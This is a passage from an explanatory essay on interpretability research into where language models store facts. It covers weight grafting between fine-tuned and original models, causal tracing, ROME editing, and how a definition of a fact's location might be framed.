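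Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits by themselves provide little or no evidence of location. Their example shows that success isn't enough, but success at the selected heads would have been informative if the best edits at random heads had failed. Researchers who report only the successful edit therefore omit the comparison that provides the evidence. The selected heads kept a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch measured which of several fixed answers the model assigned the highest probability, so these heads may still be special in some other respect.

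### Grafting weights between two versions of a model

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, criticise activation patching for a different reason. Patching a state overwrites everything earlier layers put there, so we can't tell whether a component adds a fact or only passes it on. In the two-layer network, restoring the running total after layer 2 brings y back to 1, although layer 2 adds nothing. Meng and colleagues reduced this problem by also restoring the MLPs' contributions separately, but an MLP's contribution still depends on its input.

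Nief and colleagues change the weights that act on the activations instead of changing the activations directly. They take versions of a model from before and after it learned new facts through fine-tuning (further training). As the model processes a sentence, they use the fine-tuned weights at some word positions, or in some components, and the old weights everywhere else.

The main experiments used four models with 1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters and 1,000 invented films starring real actors. After fine-tuning, a model had to complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the co-star's name was among the five most probable continuations.

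| Where the model used fine-tuned weights | Result |
|---|---|
| first actor's name and last word | nearly as accurate as the fully fine-tuned model |
| first actor's name only | partly accurate in some models |
| last word only | much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| everywhere except the last word | near zero, except in GPT-2 XL |
| everywhere except both | near zero in all four |

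These results suggest two routes to the co-star's name. In the first, which Nief and colleagues call enrichment, the model adds information about the co-star while reading the first actor's name, and general machinery uses that information later. In the second, recall, the model retrieves the co-star at the last word, even though the old weights processed the actor's name and so added nothing about the new film. Meng and colleagues' account includes only the first route, since in it attention copies an already retrieved fact to the end of the prompt.

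To study recall more closely, Nief and colleagues trained another version of each model on similar sentences without the tested facts. Replacing only this version's MLP weights and the matrix that combines the attention heads' outputs, at the last word, nearly matched the effect of replacing all the attention and MLP weights there. So this version could already search for a co-star, but it needed the new weights to find the right one. An earlier study found that blocking attention did more harm than blocking MLPs. Both findings can be correct, because a component may be essential for retrieving a fact even if it didn't change when the model learned that fact.

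Nief and colleagues call the two routes together necessary and sufficient. The last row of the table supports this for their tests, but it doesn't show that each route is necessary, because one is sometimes enough. As with the backup heads, a claim that a route is necessary has to specify which alternatives remain available. The better result for GPT-2 XL without new weights at the last word also suggests that other positions can extract the fact from an enriched name, but the researchers didn't explore this.

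Nief and colleagues studied only facts learned through fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to facts that models learn in their original training, such as those about the Eiffel Tower. When they trained Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rewordings of each, they found the same pattern, but each route was weaker on its own. Mixing two sets of weights can also disturb a model, and the mixed models sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the".

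### What "stored here" adds

Each of these experiments supports definite edit claims, none of which requires a definition of storage. Restoring one state in a specified noisy run raises the probability of "Paris" by a particular amount, and so does each specified change to the weights. Grafting shows which differences between two versions of a model are enough to produce a new answer.

"The fact is stored in layer 15" is a structure claim. It means that layer 15 holds the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris, while other layers recognise the subject, pass the answer on or do something unrelated. But a layer can show a large tracing effect when it only passes on information from elsewhere, and an edit to a layer can succeed even if that layer had no role in the original answer.

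Whether an edit erases a fact depends on what we mean by storage. In the two-layer network, setting w2 to −1 stops the model from answering "Paris", but layer 1 still contributes 1. If we then hide s and restore that contribution, y becomes 1 again. Someone who only wants to stop the answer can count the fact as erased, but anyone who resets w2 to 0 gets "Paris" back. If we had set w1 to 0 instead, neither weight would contain the fact. This difference matters for private information. Nief and colleagues warn that people could use an understanding of how models store facts to extract personal details that a model learned but no longer reveals.

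One could define a fact as stored wherever several interventions agree, though the definition would need more than a list of methods. We might require that restoring a component brings back the answer, disabling it removes the answer, and grafting it into an older version of the model supplies the answer. This is a reasonable way to make the claim testable, much as agreement between several treatments would suggest that total cholesterol itself affects the heart.

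A definition of a fact's location that uses both tracing and editing would have to apply them to the same thing. Hase and colleagues, for example, restored five neighbouring layers at one word position, while ROME changes one matrix that the model uses at every position. They also tried editing five layers at a time, and the agreement with tracing didn't improve. The definition would also have to require that the chosen place do better than others. In GPT-J, ROME can change the answer at nearly every tested layer, so adding this test to tracing would rule out almost nothing. If we instead required the best layer for editing to match the layer with the largest tracing effect, many facts would probably have no location.

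The tests would also have to be independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. In Alpaca-7B, the probes and the first set of edits agreed, but they relied on the same activations. The agreement largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits. Finally, the definition would have to allow for facts that a model stores in several places, since a definition that required a store to be necessary would count none of those places.

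Wang and Veitch describe a range of possible standards for saying where a behaviour is localised. Under the weakest, a behaviour is localised wherever some edit can change it, so any successful edit meets the standard. Under the strongest, the location must be unique or at least necessary, which it would need to be for someone to monitor truthfulness by watching a few attention heads. They accept that there may be useful standards in between, but see no use for one that a randomly chosen location would meet equally well.

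If the tests and thresholds were stated, "the fact is stored here" would be true or false of a given model. Another researcher could choose different tests and find a different location, and neither would be wrong about the network. Someone correcting a wrong answer needs a location where edits work without changing other facts, while someone removing private data needs to know that no other part of the model can still supply it.
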